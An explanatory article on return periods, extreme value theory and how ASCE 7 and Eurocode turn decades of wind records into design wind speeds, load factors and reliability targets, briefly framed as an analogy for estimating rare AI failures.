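# Return Periods and Extreme Value Theory for Rare, Severe AI Failures: What Design Wind Speeds Can Teach

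## What is a return period, and what does extreme value theory say about the largest events?

A return period is the average time between events of a given size or larger. Engineers, hydrologists and insurers use it to describe rare hazards. For instance, if a gust speed has a return period of 700 years at a site, the wind there reaches or exceeds that speed once every 700 years on average. No weather station has 700 years of records, so engineers estimate the speed from a few decades of measurements using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them.

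Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. They can test a system on only so many queries before release, and users then send it far more, so the worst failures may never have appeared in testing. Whether the engineers' methods can help is a fairly new question. *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence* (de Carvalho and Richards, 2026) traces both fields back to roughly the 1920s and 1930s and observes that nearly a century passed before serious work began to connect them. The statistics are easiest to follow for wind and floods, where they have long been used.

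### Return period, return level and exceedance probability

The return level is the size of event that belongs to a return period. If gusts at an airport exceed 91 miles per hour (mph) once in 50 years on average, then 91 mph is the 50-year return level there. Both terms rest on a probability. Let F(x) be the chance that the strongest gust of a year stays at or below x. The exceedance probability for one year is then 1 − F(x), and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Extreme Wind Speeds*, defines the return period T as its inverse:

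T = 1 / (1 − F(x))

In any one year, the wind has a 2% chance of exceeding the 50-year level and about a 0.14% chance of exceeding the 700-year level.

A return period is a long-run average, so a 50-year event need not come once every 50 years. If a 50-year gust struck last winter, the chance for next year is still 2%. Zhou and Fong (2026), in *Lost in Load Factors*, a guide for structural engineers, call it a common misconception that a 700-year wind comes once every 700 years. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, shows how uneven the gaps can be, using 98 years of records from the Embarras River in Illinois. The gaps between 10-year floods there ranged from 4 to 28 years and averaged about 10. USGS now encourages people to say "1-percent annual exceedance probability flood" instead of "100-year flood" because the older name misleads.

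What an owner usually wants to know is the chance of at least one exceedance over the life of a building. The chance of getting through one year without an exceedance is 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is that number multiplied by itself n times, and the lifetime exceedance probability is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ

For a 50-year event over 50 years, P is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. A building that could only just withstand the 50-year wind would probably meet a stronger one within 50 years. For a 700-year event over the same span, P is 6.9%, which matches Zhou and Fong's figure. USGS applies the formula to a house on a 100-year floodplain and finds a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage. The *Basic design wind speed* section of New York City's building code gives 50-year exceedance probabilities of 15, 7, 3 and 1.6%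 for return periods of 300, 700, 1,700 and 3,000 years.

The formula works for any measure of exposure, not only years. Exposure here means the amount of use over which failures can occur, such as miles driven, queries answered, or hours of operation. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each query, independently of the others, its return period is a million queries, and the probability of at least one such failure in a million queries is about 63%.

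### The limit theorem for maxima

All of this assumes that F(x) is known, but it isn't known for the extreme values of interest. Forty annual maxima provide decent evidence about the 10-year gust but no direct evidence about the 700-year gust. Estimating the 700-year gust from them requires a reason to expect the tail of the distribution to have a particular form.

The central limit theorem provides such a reason for averages, because the average of many independent values tends towards a bell curve almost regardless of the distribution they came from. A different theorem covers maxima. The largest of m independent draws from one distribution tends to increase as m grows, so statisticians shift and rescale it before looking for a limiting distribution. Fisher and Tippett showed in 1928 that if the rescaled maximum has a limiting distribution other than a single point, that distribution must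 belong to one of three families. Gnedenko proved the result rigorously in 1943 and worked out which distributions lead to which family.

One formula, the generalized extreme value distribution, covers all three. Davison, Padoan and Ribatet (2012), in *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes*, give it in a form equivalent to this, where H(x) is the chance that the maximum stays at or below x:

H(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

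The formula holds wherever the square bracket is positive. The location μ sets where a typical annual maximum lies; a year's maximum exceeds μ with a probability of 63%. The scale σ sets how much the maximum varies from year to year. The tail shape parameter ξ decides what happens far out:

- If ξ is negative, the tail has an upper limit, at μ − σ/ξ, and no event can exceed it. Maxima of uniformly distributed values behave this way.
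- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes H(x) = exp{ −exp[−(x − μ)/σ] }, the Gumbel distribution. Its tail has no upper limit but thins out exponentially. Maxima of normally or exponentially distributed values lead here, and it is the usual choice for wind.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and shrinks only as a power of x. As *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) notes, only moments of order below 1/ξ are then finite. At ξ = 0.5 the variance is already infinite, and at ξ = 1 so is the mean.

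There are so few families because a limiting distribution for maxima has to keep its form when the blocks of time get longer. The strongest gust of a decade, for example, is also the largest of ten annual maxima. For a Gumbel distribution, going from one year to m years leaves the scale σ unchanged and raises the location by σ ln m, so each tenfold increase in exposure adds the same 2.3σ to the level one should expect. With a heavy tail each tenfold increase adds more than the one before, and with a bounded tail it adds less. This is why estimates of high return levels are very sensitive to the shape parameter ξ, as Davison and colleagues warn.

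### The Gumbel return level

To find the level that goes with a return period of T years, set the chance of staying below it to 1 − 1/T and solve for x:

1 − 1/T = exp{ −exp[−(x − μ)/σ] }

Taking logarithms once and changing the sign gives −ln(1 − 1/T) = exp[−(x − μ)/σ]. Taking them again gives

x = μ + σ × [−ln(−ln(1 − 1/T))]

or, in words, location plus scale times a number that depends only on the return period. For long return periods that number is very nearly ln T. The table works it out, together with the resulting gust at an invented station with a location of 60 mph and a scale of 8 mph.

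| Return period (years) | Chance in one year | Chance of at least one in 50 years | Multiple of the scale | Gust at the invented station (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 99.5% | 2.25 | 78 |
| 50 | 2% | 63.6% | 3.90 | 91 |
| 100 | 1% | 39.5% | 4.60 | 97 |
| 300 | 0.33% | 15.4% | 5.70 | 106 |
| 700 | 0.14% | 6.90% | 6.55 | 112 |
| 1,700 | 0.059% | 2.90% | 7.44 | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 1.65% | 8.01 | 124 |

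The 700-year gust is 14 times rarer than the 50-year gust but only 21 mph faster. The difference is this small because of the Gumbel tail, and it may not be as small for other hazards.

### Ranked data and the straight line

The Gumbel return level follows a straight line with intercept μ and slope σ, so one can estimate both from data with little more than graph paper. The statistician Emil Gumbel did much to bring such methods into practical use in the early 1940s, in papers such as *The Return Period of Flood Flows* (1941).

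To estimate a return level from n annual maxima, we first sort them from smallest to largest and give each a plotting position, which is an estimate of the probability that a year's maximum stays below that value. The standard choice for the i-th value is i/(n + 1), which Mackay and Jonathan, in *Sampling Properties and Empirical Estimates of Extreme Events*, credit to Weibull, with Gumbel as its popularizer. Whatever the distribution, this is the average probability of staying below the i-th ranked value. The simpler i/n would give the largest value a probability of 1, as if nothing greater could ever happen. We then plot each maximum against −ln(−ln(i/(n + 1))). If the maxima follow a Gumbel distribution, the points fall near a straight line. We draw a line through them, extend it to the multiple of the scale for the desired return period, and read off the level.

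With 49 years of data, the largest gust is plotted at 49/50, which makes it a 50-year event and puts it at 3.90 on the horizontal axis. The smallest is at −1.36. To reach the 700-year gust, the line has to continue to 6.55, which extends it past the largest point by about half the range of the data. The data are also thin at the upper end, where they matter for this extension, with the twelve largest points spread over about half of the range.

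The position of the largest point is also a rough guess. Mackay and Jonathan show that the true return period of the largest of n values has a median of about 1.44n and no finite average. Their formula gives a 90% range of about 17 to 960 years for the largest of 49 annual maxima. Statisticians have argued over plotting positions for almost a century. Makkonen (2006), in *Plotting positions in extreme value analysis*, argues that i/(n + 1) is the only correct choice for return periods, while Mackay and Jonathan prefer the median. The choice can change the slope of the line. Many analysts now fit the distribution by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and use the plot as a check.

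### Exceedances over a threshold

Keeping only the maximum from each year wastes data, and monthly maxima have the same problem. In an example from NIST, an analyst takes the 60 monthly maxima from 60 months of daily wind speeds. These are not the 60 windiest days, because a stormy month contributes only one value and a calm month contributes its maximum even if it is low. The alternative, called peaks over threshold, keeps every independent event above a chosen high threshold u.

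This approach has its own limit theorem, which Balkema and de Haan (1974) and, independently, Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, established. For a very wide class of distributions, the amount y by which an event exceeds a high threshold approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

chance that the excess is greater than y = [1 + ξy/σᵤ]^(−1/ξ)

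ξ is the same tail shape parameter as before, and the scale σᵤ depends on the threshold. When ξ is zero, the formula reduces to exp(−y/σᵤ), so each additional σᵤ of wind speed makes an event about 2.7 times rarer.

The distribution covers the size of the events and leaves out their timing. For that, the standard model is a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year and the counts in separate periods are independent. Multiply the rate by the chance of a large enough excess, and the result is the expected number of events per year above any level x:

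λ × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σᵤ]^(−1/ξ)

A Poisson count with mean Λ is zero with probability exp(−Λ). Taking the expression above as Λ gives the chance that a year passes without an event above x. The result is the generalized extreme value distribution again, in different symbols. Pintar, Simiu and colleagues (2015) derive return levels for wind this way in *Maps of Non-hurricane Non-tornadic Wind Speeds With Specified Mean Recurrence Intervals*.

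For a Gumbel-type tail, setting the expected number of exceedances per year to 1/T gives a return level of u + σᵤ ln(λT). Suppose gusts at the invented station cross 47 mph five times a year on average, with the same scale of 8 mph. The 50-year gust is then 47 + 8 × ln 250, or 91 mph, which agrees with the table. (An expected number of 1/T per year differs slightly from a yearly probability of 1/T. At 50 years, an expected number of 0.02 corresponds to a probability of 1.98%.) Using a threshold usually yields more data than using annual maxima, but the analyst has to choose the threshold. *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* (2026) points out that neither method is better in every case.

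### What the extrapolation assumes

Both theorems depend on three main conditions, and an extrapolated return level is reliable only to the extent that these conditions hold in practice.

- The events are independent. Raw wind readings are not, because one storm produces many high gusts, so analysts group readings that are close in time and keep only the peak of each group. Some dependence does no great harm. Davison and colleagues explain that when extremes come in clusters, the maxima of a stable process still follow the generalized extreme value distribution under mild conditions, with adjusted parameters.
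- One unchanging process produces both the record and the future. Statisticians call this stationarity, and *Extreme value distribution for gamma-ray-burst prompt data* (2025) describes it as crucial. Rivers break it when cities pave their catchments, and USGS cautions that yesterday's 100-year flood may not be today's. A record can also mix several processes. Pintar and colleagues model thunderstorm winds apart from other winds for this reason.
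- The sample is large enough to have reached the tail. The theorems describe what happens as blocks grow long or thresholds grow high, and a real record stops well short of that. Pintar and colleagues describe the resulting bind: with too low a threshold the model may not match the data, and with too high a threshold few data remain to fit.

An analyst can check the first condition against the record, and the second at least for the past. The third is harder to check because nobody has observed the part of the tail that matters. A straight line through 49 points shows that the Gumbel form fits within the range of those points. Extending the line requires assuming that the regularity of the far tail is already present in the data, an assumption Davison and colleagues call "an act of faith". They add that the uncertainty can grow sharply further into the tail, that the confidence intervals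 can become alarmingly wide, and that this seems intrinsic to the problem.

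## How do building codes turn a few decades of wind records into a design wind speed?

In the United States, engineers read the wind speed for a site from maps in ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers standard that supplies the wind rules of the International Building Code. The maps show gusts with return periods of 300, 700, 1,700 and 3,000 years, and the building's importance determines which one applies. In the current edition, ASCE 7-22, the 700-year gust for Des Moines, Iowa, is 110 mph (Roegner, Lombardo and colleagues, 2024, *The influence of thunderstorm type on extreme near-surface wind speeds*). Iowa's records of peak gusts go back only to 1973.

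For the maps, Pintar and colleagues estimated the winds of thunderstorms and large weather systems from station records, and engineers at the consultancy Applied Research Associates simulated hurricanes. The maps do not include tornadoes.

### Making gusts comparable

Pintar and colleagues started with records from 1,180 stations. In the same storm, an anemometer on a tall mast in a field gives a higher reading than one on a short mast behind trees, and the peak speed is higher when averaged over three seconds than over a minute. The group therefore converted every reading to the peak 3-second gust at 10 metres (33 feet) above flat, open ground.

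Terrain was the hardest of these corrections. Trees and buildings slow the wind near the ground, and engineers describe the effect with a roughness length, which is 0.03 metres for open country. The group estimated the roughness in eight directions around most stations and weighted each direction by how often the peak gusts came from it. In theory, this weighted roughness determines how far to raise or lower the station's gusts, but the full correction gave stations in rough surroundings suspiciously high winds compared with neighbours in the open. The group therefore applied only half of it, a decision that several experts reviewed. The choice matters because the correction multiplies all of a station's gusts by the same factor, which changes the 700-year gust by that factor too.

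### Finding independent events

The stations record only gusts above about 30 mph, and some records have gaps that last for years. One station in southern Louisiana has long gaps in a record that spans 13,827 days, or about 38 years. Most places in the United States get several gusts above 30 mph every year, so a long gap almost certainly means that the station was out of order. Counting the gap as calm weather would make strong winds seem rarer than they are. NIST's *Maps of Non-hurricane Non-tornadic Extreme Wind Speeds for the Contiguous United States* calls this unconservative and therefore removes every gap of six months or more from the record, which tends to raise a station's return levels.

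This does not address short outages, which can hide the most important reading. On August 10, 2020, a derecho (a long-lived thunderstorm system with destructive straight-line winds) crossed Iowa, and the station at Cedar Rapids lost power at about the time of the highest winds. Roegner and colleagues estimated from bent and surviving street signs that a gust reached roughly 118 mph, slightly above the 1,700-year value for Des Moines, but the station's record doesn't contain it. They note that such losses are common in extreme windstorms, so the missing readings are not a random sample.

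The next step, called declustering, is to reduce each storm to its peak gust. The group first separated thunderstorm readings from all others. They then grouped successive thunderstorm readings into one cluster if the readings were no more than six hours apart. For other winds they used four days, because a large weather system can keep winds high for days. For example, a winter system that brings strong gusts on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday counts once. The group relied for both intervals on *Automated Extraction* (Lombardo and Main, 2009), which illustrated the method with about 20 years of data from three stations near New York City.

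The analyst also has to choose the threshold above which an event counts as extreme. Many studies simply take a high percentile of the data. Pintar and colleagues instead searched for the best pair of thresholds at each station, one for thunderstorms and one for other winds:

1. They listed every pair of whole-number thresholds that left between 4 and 15 events of each type per year. The lower limit ensures much more data than one maximum per year would provide, and the upper limit keeps the computation manageable.
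2. For each pair, they fitted the model and divided every event's excess over its threshold by the fitted scale. If the tail is of the Gumbel type, these ratios should follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one.
3. They sorted the ratios and plotted them against the values expected from that distribution. In a perfect fit, all the points lie on a 45-degree line.
4. They scored each pair by the largest vertical distance between any point and the line, and kept the pair with the lowest score.

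The chosen thresholds ranged from 26 to 51 mph for thunderstorms and from 28 to 65 mph for other winds. Near Roanoke, Virginia, with thresholds of 36 and 49 mph, the points follow the line closely. At a station between Atlanta and Birmingham, even the best pair of thresholds gives a poor fit, because one non-thunderstorm gust reached nearly 100 mph while the others lie between about 30 and 70 mph. The group kept that gust because it found no physical reason, such as a malfunction or a hurricane, to reject it.

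They would have preferred to have people compare the plots, but there were far too many. Because the automatic search selected thresholds for their good fit, that fit is weaker evidence for the model than it looks.

### Why thunderstorms and other winds are fitted separately

The last section gave the expected number of events per year above a level x for a single type of storm. With two types, the expected numbers add up. For Gumbel-type tails, which wind engineers assume by convention, the T-year gust is the x that solves

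λ₁ exp[−(x − u₁)/σ₁] + λ₂ exp[−(x − u₂)/σ₂] = 1/T

Here λ₁ is the number of thunderstorm events per year above the threshold u₁, σ₁ is the scale of their excesses, and λ₂, u₂ and σ₂ are the same quantities for other winds. Pintar and colleagues estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood. The equation has no closed-form solution, so they solved it numerically for x at every station for 15 return periods between 10 and 100,000 years.

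The simpler method of putting all the gusts into one sample underestimates extreme winds where several kinds of storm occur. Twisdale and Vickery showed this in 1992, as Hintermaier and Lin recount in *An Investigation of Climate Change Effects on Design Wind Speeds*.

Fitting one distribution to gusts from different kinds of storm can make the design wind speed too low. Suppose a station gets ten gusts a year above 40 mph from large weather systems and two from thunderstorms. The gusts from large systems exceed 40 mph by 5 mph on average, and those from thunderstorms by 9 mph. For an exponential tail, the maximum likelihood estimate of the scale is the average excess. That average is 5.67 mph for all 12 gusts, which gives a 700-year gust of 40 + 5.67 × ln(12 × 700), or 91 mph. Thunderstorms alone give 40 + 9 × ln(2 × 700), or 105 mph. The combined fit is 14 mph too low because most of the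 gusts used to estimate the scale come from the milder weather systems, while thunderstorms produce nearly all of the extreme gusts.

A higher threshold would reduce the error but leave fewer events. At 60 mph, this station would have only two events every five years, and thunderstorms would still account for only about half of them.

Once each type has its own distribution, combining them is easy. Let P₁ be the chance that thunderstorms exceed some speed in a given year, and P₂ the chance that other winds do. The year passes without an exceedance only if neither type produces one. If the two are independent, the chance of that is (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂), so the chance of at least one exceedance is

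P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)

Say that thunderstorms exceed 90 mph at some site with a probability of 1% a year and other winds do so with a probability of 0.5%. Then P = 1 − 0.99 × 0.995, or about 1.5%, and the return period of a 90 mph gust is 67 years. A designer who looked only at thunderstorms would have called it a 100-year gust. (The two-term equation above applies the same rule, because under the Poisson model multiplying the chances of no exceedance means adding the expected numbers.)

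Dividing storms into more types leaves fewer data for each type, so deciding how finely to divide them takes judgement. Roegner and colleagues tested whether thunderstorms need to be divided further. They used radar images to classify 215 thunderstorm events with gusts above 58 mph at 15 Iowa stations between 1996 and 2022. They then pooled the data from all the stations and fitted a Gumbel distribution to each type.

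| Storm type in Iowa | Events | 700-year gust (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Multicellular thunderstorms | 172 | 111 |
| Single-cell thunderstorms | 31 | 103 |
| Supercell thunderstorms | 12 | 93 |
| All thunderstorms together | 215 | 112 |

In Iowa, splitting the storms further would change little, because multicellular storms dominate the extremes. The supercell estimate is based on only 12 events, so it is probably not very reliable. Both the multicellular and overall estimates are close to the 110 mph that ASCE 7-22 gives for Des Moines.

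### From 575 stations to a map

Pintar and colleagues used fewer than half of the stations for the final maps. To stay in, a station had to meet five conditions:

- It had at least ten independent events of each storm type, which gives at least five observations for each parameter.
- It had at least 15 years of service after the removal of long gaps. Stations with shorter records tended to give lower return levels, which would be the unsafe direction.
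- Its yearly number of thunderstorms was in line with that of its neighbours.
- An expert saw nothing abnormal in its gusts after the corrections for height and terrain.
- An expert saw nothing anomalous in its final return levels compared with those of neighbouring stations.

The last condition could easily have been used to delete inconvenient data, so an expert reviewed the terrain, nearby buildings and underlying data for each outlier. The group removed a station only if there was a physical explanation. Most of the 605 rejected stations failed one of the first four conditions.

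Even two good airport stations with the same climate can have quite different estimates of the 700-year gust, because a violent storm happened to hit one and miss the other. To reduce this noise, the group smoothed the estimates over a grid of 200 by 200 points covering the country. For each grid point, they took the nearest 20% or so of the stations (about 115), fitted a plane to the logarithms of those stations' return levels, with more weight on the nearer stations, and read off the plane's value at that point. The 700-year gusts on the resulting map lie between roughly 90 and 110 mph, with the highest in the middle of the country. An individual station's estimate can differ from the map by up to about 20%.

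The group first chose the size of the neighbourhood with an approximate form of cross-validation, which measures how well the other stations predict one left out of the analysis. Experts judged the resulting maps too uneven, so the group enlarged the neighbourhood until the maps looked smooth enough. Smoothing can remove real local differences along with the noise, so the group widened its measure of uncertainty.

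With at least 15 years each, the 575 stations provide more than 8,600 station-years. These aren't equivalent to 8,600 years at one site, because neighbouring stations record many of the same storms and all the stations sample the same few decades. Pooling reduces the error from chance variation in one station's record, but if those decades were unusually calm across the country, the wind speeds would be too low across the whole map.

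### Why hurricanes are simulated

Station records are much less useful for hurricanes. A hurricane's strongest winds cover a small area, so a given stretch of coast may go decades without a direct hit, and a near miss reveals little about the winds a direct hit would have brought. Hintermaier and Lin write that researchers simulate storms instead because there are too few observations. The simulation draws on every recorded storm in the region, including the many that missed the site.

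Mudd, Liu and Vickery (2019), in *Development of Design Wind Speed Maps for the Caribbean*, describe an updated version of the model behind the hurricane winds in the 2010 and 2016 editions of ASCE 7. Combined with Hintermaier and Lin's account of the US maps, the procedure for one artificial storm is roughly this:

1. Draw the starting position, date, heading, forward speed and central pressure from the historical record. The lower the central pressure compared with the surroundings, the stronger the storm.
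2. Move the storm forward in steps, using statistical models of how past storms in that part of the ocean changed course and speed.
3. Update its intensity at each step. The model uses the relative intensity I, which describes the storm's strength in relation to what the sea temperature could support:

   ln Iᵢ₊₁ = c₁ ln Iᵢ + c₂ ln Iᵢ₋₁ + c₃ ln Iᵢ₋₂ + c₄Vₛ + ε

The next value depends on the last three, on the vertical wind shear Vₛ (the change of wind with height), and on a random error ε. The constants differ between regions.
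4. If the storm crosses land, weaken it. The pressure deficit t hours after landfall is Δp₀ exp(−at), where Δp₀ is the deficit at landfall and the decay rate a comes from past landfalls.
5. Calculate the wind at each site near the track from the storm's pressure, size and forward speed, and store the values.

The computer repeats this for 100,000 simulated years. Peter Vickery, who did the modelling for the US maps, says in JLC's *Changes in the Wind* that "it's like having 100,000 years' worth of wind speed records" at every site. About 143 of those years have a gust above the 700-year level, so an analyst can find the level by ranking the simulated gusts, without extending a line beyond the data.

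The simulation is still based on only about 120 years of records. It replaces an extrapolation of wind speeds at one site with assumptions about how storms form, move, strengthen and decay. This is usually an improvement, because each real storm provides many observations of those processes. But if the intensity equation is wrong for the strongest storms, the error will affect all 100,000 simulated years, and a longer simulation won't reveal it.

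Modellers can compare simulated storms with real ones. Mudd and colleagues did so in overlapping circles with a radius of 250 km across the Caribbean, using tests that a perfect model would fail at about 5% of locations by chance. Central pressure failed at 3 to 9% of locations, depending on the test, and forward speed failed at 26 to 31%. They also plotted central pressure against return period for 35 places, and in eight of them at least one historical value fell outside the model's 95% range. The model seems to reproduce the strength of storms fairly well and their forward speed less well. The Caribbean is a difficult case because it has only 50 to 60 years of effective pressure data, compared with more than 100 years for landfalls on the US coast.

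At a coastal site, the multiplication rule then applies again, to hurricanes and all other winds. Hintermaier and Lin use it to combine simulated hurricanes with the station-based estimates of Pintar and colleagues. They also note that the ASCE 7-22 maps assume a stationary climate. A new chapter on future conditions is being prepared for the 2028 edition, according to *Do the ASCE 7 wind speed maps include the effects of climate change*, an explainer from NCSEA, a US council of structural engineers' associations.

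### The European 50-year wind

Europe still starts from the 50-year wind. In March 2026, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published a new edition of its wind standard, CEN's *Eurocode 1* (2026), to replace the 2005 edition. Countries have until September 30, 2027 to adopt it, according to CEN's list of standards. In the UK, the older edition applies until it is withdrawn on March 30, 2028. BSI's *Eurocode 1* (2026), the British version of the new text, is for now meant for preparing the transition.

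The March 2024 draft of the new edition defines the basic wind speed as a 10-minute average, 10 metres above flat, open country, with a 2% chance of being exceeded each year. Each country can set its own values. European and American figures aren't directly comparable, because a 10-minute average is well below the 3-second peak of the same storm. European designers also multiply the load by a safety factor later, whereas the US maps already include most of that margin in their longer return period, so the shorter European return period doesn't mean that European buildings are weaker.

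The standards differ more fundamentally in how they treat storm types. The 2026 edition gives no guidance on thunderstorms and other local storms, or on places where several kinds of storm produce extreme winds. In such places, European engineers have to look outside the standard for a way to separate the storm types, a step already built into the US maps.

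## How does a design wind speed become a safety margin?

Until 2010, US codes worked much as the Eurocode still does. Engineers read a 50-year wind speed from a map, calculated the load this wind would put on the building, and multiplied it by a load factor of 1.6 to get the load the building had to withstand. Since the 2010 edition of ASCE 7 (ASCE 7-10), the maps have shown a much rarer wind and the load factor has been 1.0. An ordinary inland building needs about the same strength under both rules, so one can't judge its safety from the return period without also knowing the load factor.

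### Two ways to write the same load

Wind pressure increases with the square of wind speed. Zhou and Fong write the design pressure in simplified form as

W = C × V² × load factor

where V is the wind speed from the map and C combines the effects of the building's shape and height, the air density and the terrain. Because of the square, multiplying the load by 1.6 has the same effect as multiplying the speed by √1.6, or 1.26.

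A gust 26% faster than the 50-year gust is much rarer than one in 50 years. Peterka and Shahid (1998), in *Design Gust Wind Speeds in the United States*, pooled the records of many stations and arrived at a relation for places without hurricanes:

V(T) / V(50) = 0.36 + 0.1 ln(12T)

For T = 50 the right-hand side is 1.00, as it should be. For T = 700 it is 0.36 + 0.1 × 9.04, or 1.26, and the square of 1.26 is 1.6. The 50-year wind with a load factor of 1.6 and the 700-year wind with a factor of 1.0 therefore give the same design load. (The relation is a Gumbel return level in other symbols. It simplifies to 0.61 + 0.1 ln T, a straight line in ln T, with a scale equal to a tenth of the 50-year gust.)

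This holds inland on the actual maps. Line and Coulbourne, in *ASCE 7-10 Wind Provisions and Effects on Wood Design and Construction*, compared the two editions for an ordinary building in Dallas. The old map's 90 mph, with the factor of 1.6, comes to 28.2 pounds per square foot, and the new map's 115 mph comes to 28.8. The higher speeds still alarmed some engineers. The wind consultancy CPP explains in *What does the wind speed increase in ASCE 7-10 mean* that the typical building under the old rules could already withstand much more than a 50-year wind.

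### Why the maps replaced the factor

The equivalence holds only where the scale is about a tenth of the 50-year gust. At the invented station in the first section, the scale is 8 mph and the 50-year gust is 91 mph, so wind speeds increase a little more slowly with return period, and a factor of 1.6 corresponds to a 1,000-year wind. On hurricane coasts, wind speeds tend to increase faster. If a site had a 50-year gust of 100 mph and a scale of 16 mph, its 700-year gust would be 142 mph, which would require a load factor of 2.0. A factor of 1.6 would make the building strong enough only for a 126 mph gust, which has a return period of about 260 years.

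Older codes had this defect. *Mean Recurrence Intervals of Ultimate Wind Loads* (Simiu, Heckert and Whalen) reported that the load factors in the 1993 edition and its 1980s predecessors left structures in hurricane regions at substantially higher risk than those elsewhere. Codes also used importance factors, which multiplied the load by 0.77 to 1.15 depending on the type of building. *Frequently Asked Wind Questions* (Guglielmo) explains that these factors would have to vary between hurricane regions and the rest of the country, and even along the coast, to provide equal risk. When each return period has its own map, the mapped speeds already account for the local slope of the tail. *Ultimate Wind Load Design Gust Wind Speeds in the United States* (Vickery, Wadhera and colleagues, 2009) calls the move to separate maps the most significant change from the previous maps.

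Design loads on the coast did change. In Line and Coulbourne's comparison, the design pressure for an ordinary building in open terrain fell by 15% in Miami and 28% in Virginia Beach, partly because the newer hurricane simulations produced lower winds over most of a storm's area.

### Risk categories

The choice of map depends on what would happen if the building failed. The table describes ASCE 7's four risk categories roughly as a presentation by ASCE (2021) does. The 50-year probabilities come from Hintermaier and Lin, and the last column follows from Peterka and Shahid's relation.

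| Risk category | Buildings | Return period of design wind (years) | Chance of exceedance in 50 years | Equivalent factor on the 50-year load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low hazard to human life | 300 | 15% | 1.39 |
| II | Most homes and commercial buildings | 700 | 7% | 1.60 |
| III | Substantial risk to human life | 1,700 | 3% | 1.83 |
| IV | Essential facilities, such as hospitals | 3,000 | 1.7% | 1.99 |

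ASCE 7 used to call these occupancy categories. Modern Steel Construction's *The Performance Basis for ASCE 7-10* (2010) explains that the name changed because the acceptable risk depends on more than a building's use, particularly on how many people its failure would endanger. A water treatment plant that serves thousands of people and has no backup belongs in a higher category than an identical plant in a system with several others.

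Moving a building from category II to category IV makes its design wind more than four times rarer but raises the load by only about 24%, again because the Gumbel tail is thin.

Codes also accept a design speed that winds will exceed much more often if the damage would be minor. Too much sway in a storm can crack partitions and glazing, and Zhou and Fong note that ASCE 7 and a design guide for steel buildings recommend checking sway against a 10- or 25-year wind. For a category III building in Boston, the 10-year gust is 74 mph and the 1,700-year gust is 124 mph, so the load for the sway check is 36% of the load for the strength check.

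### Load, strength and target reliability

A building can survive a wind above the design speed or, if it is weak, fail in a slower one, so the code has to allow for uncertainty in both the load and the strength.

Until the 1960s, engineers provided a safety margin by keeping calculated stresses below some fraction of the limit, for example 60% of the stress at which steel yields. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, points out that nobody knew what risk of failure the resulting safety factor of 5/3 implied. The factor was a value judgment based on experience. In 1979, Ellingwood and three colleagues developed a replacement, which entered the US load standard in 1982. They treated the load Q and the resistance R (the strength) as random quantities, so the probability of failure is the chance that R is less than Q.

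Most engineers never calculate that probability. They check that

γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + … < φRₙ

Here each Q is a load from the code, such as wind or the weight of the building, and γ is its load factor. Rₙ is the calculated strength. The resistance factor φ is usually below 1 and reduces Rₙ to allow for weak materials and imperfect construction. Code writers choose the factors so that a member passing the check has a probability of failure close to a target.

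The invented station, where the 700-year gust is 112 mph, shows why strength matters so much. Suppose that nine in ten buildings of one design would fail only at 140 mph, while one in ten would fail at 120 mph because of poor steel or workmanship. In any year, the chance of a gust of at least 140 mph is about 0.0045%, and the chance of one of at least 120 mph is about 0.055%. A randomly chosen building's chance of failing is then 0.9 × 0.0045% + 0.1 × 0.055%, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. That is about a fifteenth of the chance of a gust above the design speed. But the weak tenth of the buildings accounts for more than half of the failures, and better wind data would not prevent those failures.

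Engineers usually express the target as a reliability index, β. In the simplest case, this is the number of standard deviations between the average margin (strength minus load) and zero. If the margin is normally distributed, an index of 3.0 means a failure probability of 0.13%. Spread over 50 years, this is about 1 in 37,000 a year, close to the published target for ordinary buildings. Scott (2019), in *ASCE 7-16 Wind Changes Affecting the Design Provisions*, lists the index for each category, and Modern Steel Construction gives the matching annual probabilities. They apply to a single member or connection whose failure is gradual and does not spread. (The magazine prints the category IV probability as 5 × 10⁻⁵. An index of 3.5 corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁶, which the table uses.)

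| Risk category | Target index β | Highest acceptable chance of failure per year | Chance per year of exceeding the design wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2.5 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 300 |
| II | 3.0 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 700 |
| III | 3.25 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| IV | 3.5 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

For an ordinary (category II) building, the target failure probability is nearly 50 times lower than the probability that wind exceeds the design speed. If a failure would be sudden and lead to widespread damage, the target drops to about 1 in 1.4 million a year.

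The actual gap can be wider. In *Mean Recurrence Intervals of Failure Wind Loads*, Duthinh, Main and colleagues simulated one steel frame of an industrial building, accounting for wind direction and the way steel bends before it gives way. The wind needed to make the frame fail had a return period on the order of 100,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 2,000 over 50 years. This estimate is probably optimistic because they assumed that uncertainties in the wind loading and the steel were negligible. Such uncertainties can raise the probability of failure considerably, as the weak tenth at the invented station shows.

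### From reliability targets to return periods

In *Risk-Informed Mean Recurrence Intervals for Updated Wind Maps in ASCE 7-16*, McAllister, Wang and Ellingwood (2018) calculated how rare the design wind has to be to reach the target indices. Their analysis confirmed the 300-, 700- and 1,700-year periods that ASCE 7-10 already used for categories I, II and III. Category IV had shared the 1,700-year map with category III despite its higher target, and the analysis gave it a separate 3,000-year period.

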